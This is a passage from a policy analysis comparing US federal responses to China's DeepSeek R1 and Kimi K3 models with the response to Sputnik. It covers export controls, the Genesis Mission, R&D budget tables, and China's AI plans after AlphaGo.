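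PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* lists the committee's recommendations. The committee wanted wider, better-enforced export controls, and it wanted the government to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI". The last recommendation resembles the American worry of 1957, but the committee wanted better warning of what China can do and did not ask the government to build anything.

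DeepSeek clearly caused these measures, since nobody had proposed banning the app before it became popular. Banning the app from official phones costs almost nothing and creates no agency that could do more later.

### How chip controls became looser

In January 2025, the best Nvidia AI chip Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20. Nvidia had designed it after the Biden administration banned the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. If DeepSeek pushed Washington toward tougher restrictions, the H20 was the obvious next target.

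Washington at first tightened its controls on chip exports. In April the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the restriction became public in the same week as the committee's report. But officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and did not name DeepSeek. Biden's officials had already considered limiting the H20, though DeepSeek may have hastened the decision.

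The restriction lasted three months. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China enough chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent.

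The administration had also dropped Biden's three-group rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It thought the rule would burden American firms and offend friendly countries.

So within a year of the "Sputnik moment" Washington was offering China better chips than before. Much of the reason was that China had threatened to withhold rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and Trump wanted a trade truce. DeepSeek's success was also a poor guide to what the government would do next, because both sides of the dispute over export controls could cite it. Supporters of the controls thought it showed that China still had too many American chips. Nvidia thought it showed that Chinese engineers would manage without American chips, so the United States might as well earn money by selling them.

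### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, six months after Trump had ordered it. It proposes more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, diplomacy and security. Most would remove rules, speed up permits for data centers and power lines, or help companies export American AI. Private companies would keep building the most advanced models.

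The plan does not name DeepSeek, but the company seems likely to have influenced two parts of it. The first is the support for open-weight models. The Biden administration had studied these models mainly to decide whether to restrict them, and decided not to for the time being. Trump's plan instead called for leading American open models, because such models could become global standards. The second is an instruction to test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. American companies had also cited DeepSeek in their lobbying. OpenAI, for example, told the White House in March 2025 that R1 showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking.

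Two small measures followed from this. Testing went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which the administration had created in June by renaming Biden's AI Safety Institute. In September CAISI's staff published a comparison in which DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security. CAISI is close to the team of specialists that Fist had asked Congress for, but it has struggled to keep its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics.

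In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, $75 million toward building open models for scientists. Nvidia added $77 million. The NSF's share was about 13 times the reported cost of the final training run for DeepSeek's V3, but a tiny fraction of what the leading American companies were spending.

The plan also prepared for a larger program, the Genesis Mission. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) connects the mission with the plan's promise to create the world's best scientific datasets for AI.

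### The Genesis Mission

Trump founded the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, ten months after the DeepSeek alarm. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The US-China Commission had used the same comparison a year earlier to ask for AGI, but the Genesis Mission is meant to use AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors.

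The Department of Energy runs the mission, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, coordinates the other agencies. The department has to build a shared platform that gives researchers access to government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The order set a series of deadlines:

- within 60 days, a list of at least 20 scientific challenges;
- within 90 days, an inventory of the computers available;
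- within 120 days, a first set of data and models, and a plan for adding more;
- within 240 days, a review of robotic laboratories;
- within 270 days, which fell on 21 August 2026, a platform working on at least one challenge.

In July 2026 the administration announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies for the Genesis Mission (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). By then the mission's challenges ranged from finding the causes of chronic disease to designing nuclear weapon components. Researchers would also use AI to search 150 petabytes of NASA's space data.

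Neither document mentions DeepSeek, and the order refers to "a race for global technology dominance" without naming China. Members of Congress were more direct. When Kratsios defended Genesis at a hearing that month, the Republican chairman, Brian Babin, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority "and is spending accordingly", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a news agency report.

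The idea behind Genesis is older than R1. In 2024 the Department of Energy proposed a program called FASST that would combine its data, supercomputers and laboratories to build AI for science and security. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to give it $2.4 billion a year, but Congress did not pass it. This fits Kingdon's account, in which old proposals are taken up when a policy window opens. But the change of president and the general rivalry with China could have opened that window without DeepSeek, and there is no direct evidence that DeepSeek did.

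### How much of the $5 billion is new?

Very little of the $5 billion appears to be new money. Trump's order provides no funding and repeatedly makes the work depend on what Congress has appropriated. At the July hearing, Kratsios said the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies (Scientific American, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). He also said total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

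The first awards followed the same pattern. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing on his own website, found that this included $79 million for a long-running computing program and $16 million for an existing fusion experiment. The department offered another $293 million in March 2026. As Lockwood understands it, the department took this money from its research offices, relabeled it as Genesis funding, and let the same offices compete to get it back. He is one commentator, but his account agrees with what Kratsios told Congress.

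The sums that individual agencies announced in July, which AIP and GovCon Wire reported, are as follows:

| Agency | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, fiscal year 2027 | over $1.3 billion |
| National Science Foundation | about $560 million |
| Department of Energy research awards | over $250 million |
| Pentagon, fiscal year 2026 | over $200 million |
| NASA, over several years | over $100 million |

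These add up to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the headline figure. More than half of that is Pentagon money for 2027, and Congress had not yet passed the 2027 spending bills. Companies and other partners promised a further $800 million, some of it in kind. Google, for example, promised $40 million worth of access to its models and computers.

The clearest candidate for new money is the president's 2027 budget request. According to FedScoop, it would give the Department of Energy $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. But it would cut the department's Office of Science by 13 percent, or about $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion, which would offset most of the increase.

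NASA also began in 1958 mostly with staff and laboratories the government already had. But its budget then grew quickly, while Genesis's had not grown comparably by the end of 2026.

### Why Genesis is not a national AGI project

Genesis is public and has a director, but its goal is to help scientists make discoveries, and nobody in the program has the job of building AGI. It has more than 20 separate challenges, so it resembles ARPA's list of projects more than the effort to build a bomb or land on the Moon.

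The people doing the work are also different. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects that won awards in July, national laboratories lead 87, companies lead 19 and nonprofits lead four. The companies that build the most advanced models take part as partners and suppliers, and the government has not merged their research or taken charge of it.

The program also doesn't match the leading companies in scale. Lockwood lists three Genesis supercomputers, called Lux, Equinox and Solstice. Lux and Equinox will each have about 10,000 chips, five times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The chips are also better, so the government could probably train a model of that kind itself. But $5 billion is less than 2 percent of the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

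One could still see Genesis as preparation for a superintelligence project. Harris and Harris wanted the Department of Energy to supervise one, and Genesis gives the department a secure computing platform, agreements with AI companies and experience working with them. Creating NASA in 1958 was not a level 5 response either, but it made one much easier in 1961. By then, though, NASA's engineers had studied a Moon landing and were developing the rockets for it. The comparison is weak unless Genesis develops a similar plan for AGI.

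### Kimi K3 as a second test

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in at least some comparisons, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 had only matched an OpenAI model, so if a rival's public success pushes governments into bigger projects, K3 should have had a larger effect than R1.

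Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science council, reacted much as he had to R1, arguing that the government should do less. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a recent push to make federal agencies approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race." He told Axios that the United States would win if it stayed with Trump's existing policies, and that the danger was "bureaucratic controls".

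In a social media post, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Americans should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration settled on defending open-weight models in general while accusing Chinese companies of theft. This position would let it punish Moonshot without restricting the open models that American businesses use.

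Americans in 1957 took Sputnik as evidence that Soviet science and schools were better, so they spent money on their own. If the accusation was right and K3 was good because Moonshot had copied an American model on American chips, the United States did not need to catch up, and tighter protection of its models and chips would be enough. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models when it responded to American threats of investigations and sanctions, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It also argued that distillation was common in both countries.

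Even the campaign against distillation began before K3. In April 2026, Newsday reported on a White House memo and a House bill on the subject. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, warned then that separating unauthorized distillation from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He also doubted that Trump would want to upset Chinese President Xi Jinping before their meeting in May.

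Some in Congress wanted to help American competitors. In early September, a bill advanced that would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The bill is the closest the response to K3 came to mobilization, and it aims more to get people to use American models than to fund new ones. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came later that month, consists of voluntary commitments by American companies.

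### Closing the remote-access gap

A Chinese company can use banned chips without importing them by renting time on them in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this, and it took effect three days later. Data centers abroad need a license for advanced American chips if they supply "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

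The department's export control office, BIS (2026), names neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek in its announcement. Thailand's place on the list matches Kratsios' accusation, but officials had drafted limits on shipments to Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, a year before K3. The House also passed a bill on remote access in 2024, before R1 existed, and later passed another version.

A scandal could also explain the rule's timing. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting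 too late against Megaspeed. BIS, unusually for an agency, acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. K3 probably added to the pressure, but the Megaspeed scandal better explains why the rule came in November.

The restrictions may be working. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai is behind schedule on its next large model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes these details to unnamed people familiar with the matter, so they should be read with some caution. If the details are accurate, restrictions remain a cheaper way for Washington to keep its lead than a national project.

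### The House chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had begun investigating in April, before K3. The report's examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies chose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

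In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, the committee's chairman and a fellow chairman draw a comparison with Huawei rather than Sputnik. They recall that small American phone companies kept buying Huawei's equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Chinese equipment from American networks. They think AI could be worse, because a company can download a model, change it, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

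They also worry about what the models can do. They cite an American AI company's report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its makers had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. They think one can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model.

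The proposals include tracking where Chinese models are in use, keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, sharing information about threats, and punishing illicit distillation. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take years and cost billions. Only one group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", points toward mobilization, and it is about open models that businesses can afford. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) similarly argues that America's bet on frontier models could be losing to a cheaper, open alternative.

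A government that feared losing a race to AGI might build AGI itself. If it mainly fears that its businesses will come to depend on Chinese software, a good, cheap American open model would be a better remedy than AGI. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release from the chairmen, published by the House Select Committee on China, accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick had used the same word in 2025 to describe the effect he hoped American chips would have on China.

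### Talks with Beijing

Meanwhile, the two governments began to negotiate. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed how to keep criminals and terrorists from using the most powerful models. Bessent said China wanted to talk because of the American lead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

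This continued despite K3 and the accusations of theft. In September, two months after the model's release, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as a channel for AI safety. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

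These are statements of intent, so they count as level 1, but they aim to make competition less dangerous, while most other level 1 responses raise the alarm. They also affected what the administration was willing to do at level 2. Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If protecting a trade truce justified delaying action against one company in Singapore, it would also be a reason not to start a national project to beat China to AGI.

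## What happened to public research money

The US government's spending commitments for research and development (R&D) grew by at least 55 percent between fiscal 1955 and fiscal 1957, before Sputnik, and by another 70 percent between fiscal 1957 and fiscal 1959. People often cite the second increase as proof that Sputnik made the country invest in science, but most of it went to developing weapons. After DeepSeek released R1, Congress kept research budgets nearly level, while the president tried to cut them.

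Official figures measure this money in three ways. Budget authority is what the law allows agencies to commit, obligations are what they actually commit in a year (for example by signing a contract), and outlays are what they pay out, often later. Figures here for the 1950s and 1960s are obligations unless otherwise noted. Fiscal years then began in July, so fiscal 1957 ended three months before Sputnik. Eisenhower's first budget proposal after the launch was for fiscal 1959.

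| Fiscal year | All R&D | Basic research | All R&D in 2024 dollars | All R&D relative to total federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | $2.04 or $2.53 billion | $0.13 billion | $24 or $30 billion | 3.0 or 3.7% |
| 1957 | $3.93 billion | $0.26 billion | $44 billion | 5.1% |
| 1959 | $6.69 billion | $0.47 billion | $72 billion | 7.3% |
| 1961 | $9.06 billion | $0.81 billion | $95 billion | 9.3% |
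| 1966 | $15.32 billion | $1.58 billion | $148 billion | 11.4% |
| 2024 | $194.2 billion | $47.5 billion | $194 billion | 2.9% |

The amounts come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D*, except for the higher 1955 figure. The inflation adjustment uses consumer prices. The 2024 total is much too low for a fair comparison because officials have used a narrower definition of development since 2016. That definition leaves out about $51 billion of Pentagon work in 2024, mostly upgrades to weapons already in service, according to the center's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026). Adding this work would raise the total to about $246 billion, or 3.6 percent of federal spending.

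### How fast was spending growing before Sputnik?

One official table shows public R&D spending rising 92 percent in the two years before fiscal 1957, while another shows 55 percent. Adjusted for inflation, the increases are 83 and 48 percent, compared with 64 percent for 1957–59. Growth after Sputnik was therefore slower than before according to the first table, but faster according to the second.

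The 55 percent comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*. Both tables have the same totals for 1956 and 1957 but differ by $488 million for 1955, and neither includes an explanation. Buildings and equipment cannot be the reason, since adding them to the lower figure brings it to only $2.25 billion. In the table with the higher figure, nondefense funding totals $382 million, so at least $106 million of the gap must be in defense.

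The most likely explanation is that agencies changed how they counted. The table with the lower 1955 figure starts separating research from development in 1956, and its total rises by 46 percent that year. With the higher 1955 figure, the rise is only 18 percent, which would make sense if someone had revised that figure to match the new method. This is an inference, but if it is right, 55 percent is the better estimate of growth before Sputnik.

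How much Sputnik added depends on what would have happened without it:

| If this had continued after 1957 | R&D in 1959 would have been | Actual 1959 figure compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 92 percent in two years | $7.56 billion | $0.87 billion lower |
| Growth of 55 percent in two years | $6.10 billion | $0.59 billion higher |
| The dollar increase of 1955–57, using the higher 1955 figure | $5.33 billion | $1.36 billion higher |

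The yearly figures suggest that Sputnik increased R&D funding. Growth slowed to 16 percent in fiscal 1958, which began before the launch, then jumped to 46 percent in fiscal 1959. If funding had grown by 16 percent again in fiscal 1959, it would have reached $5.31 billion, $1.38 billion less than the actual figure. Leaving aside the doubtful 92 percent, Sputnik may have caused a fifth to a half of the $2.76 billion increase.

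Outlays probably overstate the effect. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development* shows the Defense Department's R&D outlays more than doubling in one year, from $2.18 billion in 1958 to $4.95 billion in 1959. Defense obligations rose by only 46 percent that year. Total R&D outlays were about 30 percent below obligations in 1957 and 1958, but less than 5 percent below them in each of the next four years. Such a sudden change suggests a new accounting method, though the table has no note about one.

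### Missiles first, space later

Defense accounted for $2.23 billion of the increase between 1957 and 1959, or 81 percent. It had supplied a similar share, 84 percent, of the growth in the previous two years. By type of work, 85 percent of the increase went to development, which means designing, building and testing hardware, rather than research. Missile programs older than Sputnik were moving toward deployment in these years. ARPA's entire first budget equaled less than a fifth of the increase.

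Funding for R&D outside defense did grow faster, rising 58 percent in 1955–57 and 88 percent in 1957–59. But it started from a small base and was still only $1.14 billion in 1959.

NASA's research outlays were $115 million in fiscal 1959, up from $55 million for its predecessor in 1957. These figures exclude military space projects, which are counted under defense. The obligations table first lists civilian space separately in 1961, at $777 million, or 9 percent of federal R&D. By 1966 it had reached $4.98 billion, about a third of the total. Space accounted for two thirds of the growth in federal R&D over those five years, while defense R&D grew by only 8 percent. The huge spending associated with the space race therefore came after Kennedy's 1961 decision to go to the Moon, and Sputnik led to it only indirectly.

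Space funding began to fall after 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. It fell to $3.80 billion in 1969 and $2.70 billion in 1974, when it was 46 percent below its peak even without adjusting for inflation. Congress did not keep the budget at its peak once NASA had paid for most of the hardware.

### Basic research and the National Science Foundation

Federal funding for basic research tripled, from $262 million in 1957 to $815 million in 1961. But it had already grown by 27 percent in the last fiscal year before Sputnik, and it grew by 28, 39, 27 and 38 percent in the next four. Steady growth of 27 percent would have brought it to $684 million by 1961, which would account for about three quarters of the actual increase. Few budgets grow that fast for long, so Sputnik may have contributed more than the remaining quarter of the increase.

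Funding for applied research, which aims at a practical use, grew by only 3 percent in fiscal 1957, then by 12, 17 and 47 percent in the next three years. This clearer change is better evidence of a Sputnik effect than the headline total, because applied research funding had hardly been growing before.

Funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF) also rose suddenly. Congress had created the foundation in 1950 to support basic research and science education, and its budget was $4.7 million in 1953. For fiscal 1959 it received $132.9 million, nearly triple the year before, according to *NSF and Postwar US Science* (Blevins, 2025). Education got the largest boost, and its $62 million was more than the foundation's entire 1958 budget.

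Much of this money expanded programs that already existed. The NSF had been running courses since 1954 to update teachers' knowledge of science and mathematics. Blevins adds that the NSF's education work became a model for the science parts of the National Defense Education Act. So Congress again used the shock to pay for something specialists had already developed.

The NSF's budget had also grown about tenfold in the five years before Sputnik, though from almost nothing. Because so much of the new money went to education, the agency's research outlays rose only from $31 million in 1958 to $47 million in 1959. Its extra $83 million or so was very important to science teachers, but it equaled just 3 percent of the rise in federal R&D.

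### Tabarrok's contrast

In Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that Americans answered Sputnik with "investment and ambition" and DeepSeek with "defensiveness and retreat". Most of his figures are roughly right, but some need correcting:

| Tabarrok's claim | What the figures show |
|---|---|
| NSF funding tripled in a year | Nearly: from just under $50 million to $132.9 million |
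| It grew more than tenfold by the end of the decade | About threefold by 1960. NSF research outlays reached ten times their 1957 level in 1969 |
| NASA's budget reached nearly 5 percent of federal spending | About 4 percent in 1966, counting only R&D outlays |
| R&D rose to well over 10 percent of federal spending | Yes, about 12 percent in 1964 and 1965 |
| Trump proposed cutting the NSF by 56 percent and medical research by nearly 40 percent | Yes, but Congress refused |

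The last row matters most. Tabarrok compares what Congress approved after Sputnik with what a president requested after DeepSeek. Eisenhower also wanted to spend less than many in Congress did, so a fair comparison would use the final budgets in both cases.

He also counts 1960s spending as part of the response to Sputnik. Most of the growth in NASA's budget followed Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs, which came more than three years after Sputnik. By that standard, it would be too early to judge the response to DeepSeek.

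### The budgets after DeepSeek

Sputnik was launched during federal fiscal year 1958, and the DeepSeek alarm came during fiscal 2025. Fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, is therefore the counterpart of fiscal 1959.

Congress had an early chance to respond when it funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year, but it kept spending mostly at 2024 levels. Trump signed the law on 15 March 2025, less than seven weeks after the market fall. Nine days later he canceled $234 million that Congress had included for NSF research equipment and facilities, saying it was not a true emergency expense.

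According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, R&D budget authority fell from $182.4 billion in 2024 to $175.5 billion in 2025, a drop of 4 percent, or about 6 percent after inflation. The 2025 figure is preliminary, and it is not clear why it fell when Congress had kept budgets level. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) suggests that the 2024 figure may include money left over from earlier years, that the government may have canceled unspent funds, or that agencies may have moved money from research to other work.

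For 2026 Trump proposed $136.9 billion for federal research and development, 22 percent less than in 2025. R&D outside defense would have fallen by 37 percent and basic research by 34 percent. AI was one of the few fields he wanted to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) shows that he asked to cut the foundation's budget by 57 percent but raise its AI spending by 3 percent, to $655 million. AI's share of that budget would have risen from 7 to 17 percent, mainly because of the cuts to everything else.

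The $136.9 billion excludes another $37.1 billion for military R&D that the administration expected from a separate budget law, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Including that money, as well as buildings and equipment, the Congressional Research Service puts the request at $181.4 billion, only 6 percent below 2025. The additional $37.1 billion is more than the whole increase of 1957–59, which was about $28 billion in 2024 dollars.

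This weakens the claim of a general retreat, especially since most of the money after Sputnik also went to the military. But the $37.1 billion is the amount the administration planned on, and the Pentagon may have committed a different amount to R&D. There is also no sign that DeepSeek prompted the planned spending.

### What Congress enacted for 2026

Congress rejected the deep cuts. Trump signed most of the civilian science budgets in January 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*) and the defense and medical research budgets in early February. The five agencies below would have received 92 percent of the R&D money in Trump's request.

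| Agency | Enacted for 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department research, development and testing | $148.6 billion | +3% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research | $47.5 billion | +1% |
| NASA | $24.4 billion | −2% |
| Energy Department, selected research accounts | $21.0 billion | −0.4% |
| National Science Foundation | $8.8 billion | −3% |

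Together, these budgets grew about 2 percent from 2025, which is less than inflation. Their total is not comparable with the $175.5 billion for 2025, because they also pay for other things, such as NASA's operations and upgrades to weapons already in service. Still, under any reasonable way of counting, the increase is far smaller than the 46 percent rise of fiscal 1959.

Some of this money may not reach researchers either. The Pentagon reportedly used $8 billion of its 2025 research funds to pay troops during that autumn's government shutdown. Joel Widder (2026) found in *IMHO* that the NSF's research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but that its six traditional research divisions had lost 16 percent. The NSF's newer technology division gained 46 percent, offsetting about a third of that loss.

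That technology division came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed partly to compete with China. The act authorized $17.8 billion for the NSF in 2026, but an authorization only sets a target. Congress must still provide the money each year, and it provided about half. This is perhaps the clearest missed opportunity after DeepSeek. Supporters of more research money already had a plan that Congress had approved, but calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" did not get it fully funded.

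### Where the 2027 budget stands

In April 2026 Trump again asked for deep cuts. Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026) compares his request with the bills from the House Appropriations Committee:

| Agency or program | Final 2026 | Trump's request for 2027 | House committee for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $47.2 billion | $41.2 billion | $47.3 billion |
| National Science Foundation | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion |
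| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8.4 billion | $7.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
| NASA science | $7.25 billion | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion |
| DARPA, as ARPA is now called | $4.4 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.1 billion |

DARPA is the only one of the five for which Trump wanted an increase, so he again favored military research over civilian science.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its science bills on 12 November. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that they contain modest increases for the NSF and NASA science. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, puts the Senate's figure for the NSF at about $8.83 billion, 1 percent above 2026.

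In early December the House and Senate had not agreed on a budget, and agencies were operating at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that runs until 11 December. A year earlier, the House committee had proposed $7 billion for the NSF and the Senate committee $9 billion, and the final figure was $8.75 billion. If this year's negotiations end similarly, civilian science will get roughly the same amount again, which will be less after inflation.

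### Has private money taken the state's place?

One reply to Tabarrok, which he partly accepts, is that companies are now making the investment the government once made. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. That is about 1.6 times federal R&D in 2024, under the current official definition, and 3.5 times nondefense federal R&D in 2025. It is also nearly as much as the government committed to civilian space R&D over the nine years from 1961 to 1969, the years of the Moon program, which was about $310 billion in 2024 dollars.

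But most of the $300 billion was for data centers and chips, many of which serve paying customers, so it is not research money. The better comparison is with the companies' own R&D, which Tabarrok puts at more than $200 billion a year. That is slightly more than the $194 billion the federal government committed in 2024, but probably not more than the federal total if the excluded Pentagon work is added.

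Private R&D also funds different work from public R&D. About half of federal basic research money goes to health, and much of the rest to physics, space and the earth sciences. An AI company has little reason to pay for a telescope or a study of a rare disease. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital cannot replace public investment in science, "especially basic and use-inspired research". It offers little evidence for this, but the proposed cuts support the point. They fell mainly on fields that AI companies do not fund, while Trump wanted to protect AI, where private money is most plentiful.

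The government had never paid for much of frontier AI, so companies did not take it over from the government either. Trump requested $655 million for AI at the NSF, about 0.2 percent of what the cloud companies planned to spend. Private investment is therefore a poor reason to cut public science.

Private funding is a better explanation for why nobody in power asked Congress to pay for AGI. In 1961 no company was going to pay for a Moon landing, so it would happen only if the government paid. In 2025 companies were already paying to develop AI, in the hope of making a profit. To match the cloud companies' $300 billion, Congress would have had to more than double federal R&D spending.

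## What the Chinese state did after AlphaGo and DeepSeek

In a race scenario, two governments react to each other, so the Chinese side needs the same test as the American one. China had its own "Sputnik moment" years before DeepSeek. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London lab DeepMind, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it defeated Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China and then the world's best player. Eight weeks later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

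Unlike AlphaGo, R1 was a Chinese success. If states start national AI projects only when they fear falling behind, R1 should have made one less likely in China.

| Measure | Date | What came before it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Internet Plus" AI plan | May 2016 | The "Internet Plus" policy of 2015 | 1 |
| AI megaproject | February 2017 | A proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering | 4 |
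| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | The two measures above | 3, with some 4 |
| National AI fund | 17 January 2025 | State funds for chips | 4 |
| Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders | 17 February 2025 | Efforts to revive private business | 1 |
| Venture capital guidance fund | March 2025 | Older state investment funds | 4 |
| "AI Plus" policy | August 2025 | The same slogan in March 2024 | 1, with some 4 |
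| Five-year plan for 2026–30 | March 2026 | AI Plus, and chip plans going back to 2014 | 4, close to 5 for chips |

### Which Go match mattered?

Accounts of China's "Sputnik moment" disagree about when it happened. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, dates it to AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, dates it to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol a year earlier. Ding and Quartz both rely on a *New York Times* article that drew on two unnamed professors who had advised the government on its AI plan. Much of the evidence that AlphaGo influenced Chinese officials therefore comes from two anonymous people, who were in a position to know but may have exaggerated to tell a better story.

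Ke Jie's match came too late to explain much about China's AI plan, which followed eight weeks later. A plan that involves most of the Chinese government takes far longer than that to draft. The government had already made AI a megaproject, a status that it reserves for its top research priorities and that brings substantial money, and Premier Li Keqiang had included AI in his annual report to the legislature for the first time. The authorities also reportedly stopped Chinese websites from showing the match live, so they were not trying to alarm the public with it.

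The match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate, but the dates around it point both ways:

- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
- April 2016: three ministries publish a plan for China to make 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020.
- May 2016: four agencies publish a three-year plan for the AI industry. CSET's translation of the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* introduces it as one of China's earliest national AI strategies. It covers smart homes, self-driving cars, wearable devices and robots.
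- July 2016: the government announces 15 megaprojects for the years to 2030, including quantum communication and neuroscience. AI is not one of them.
- February 2017: it adds "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" as the sixteenth.

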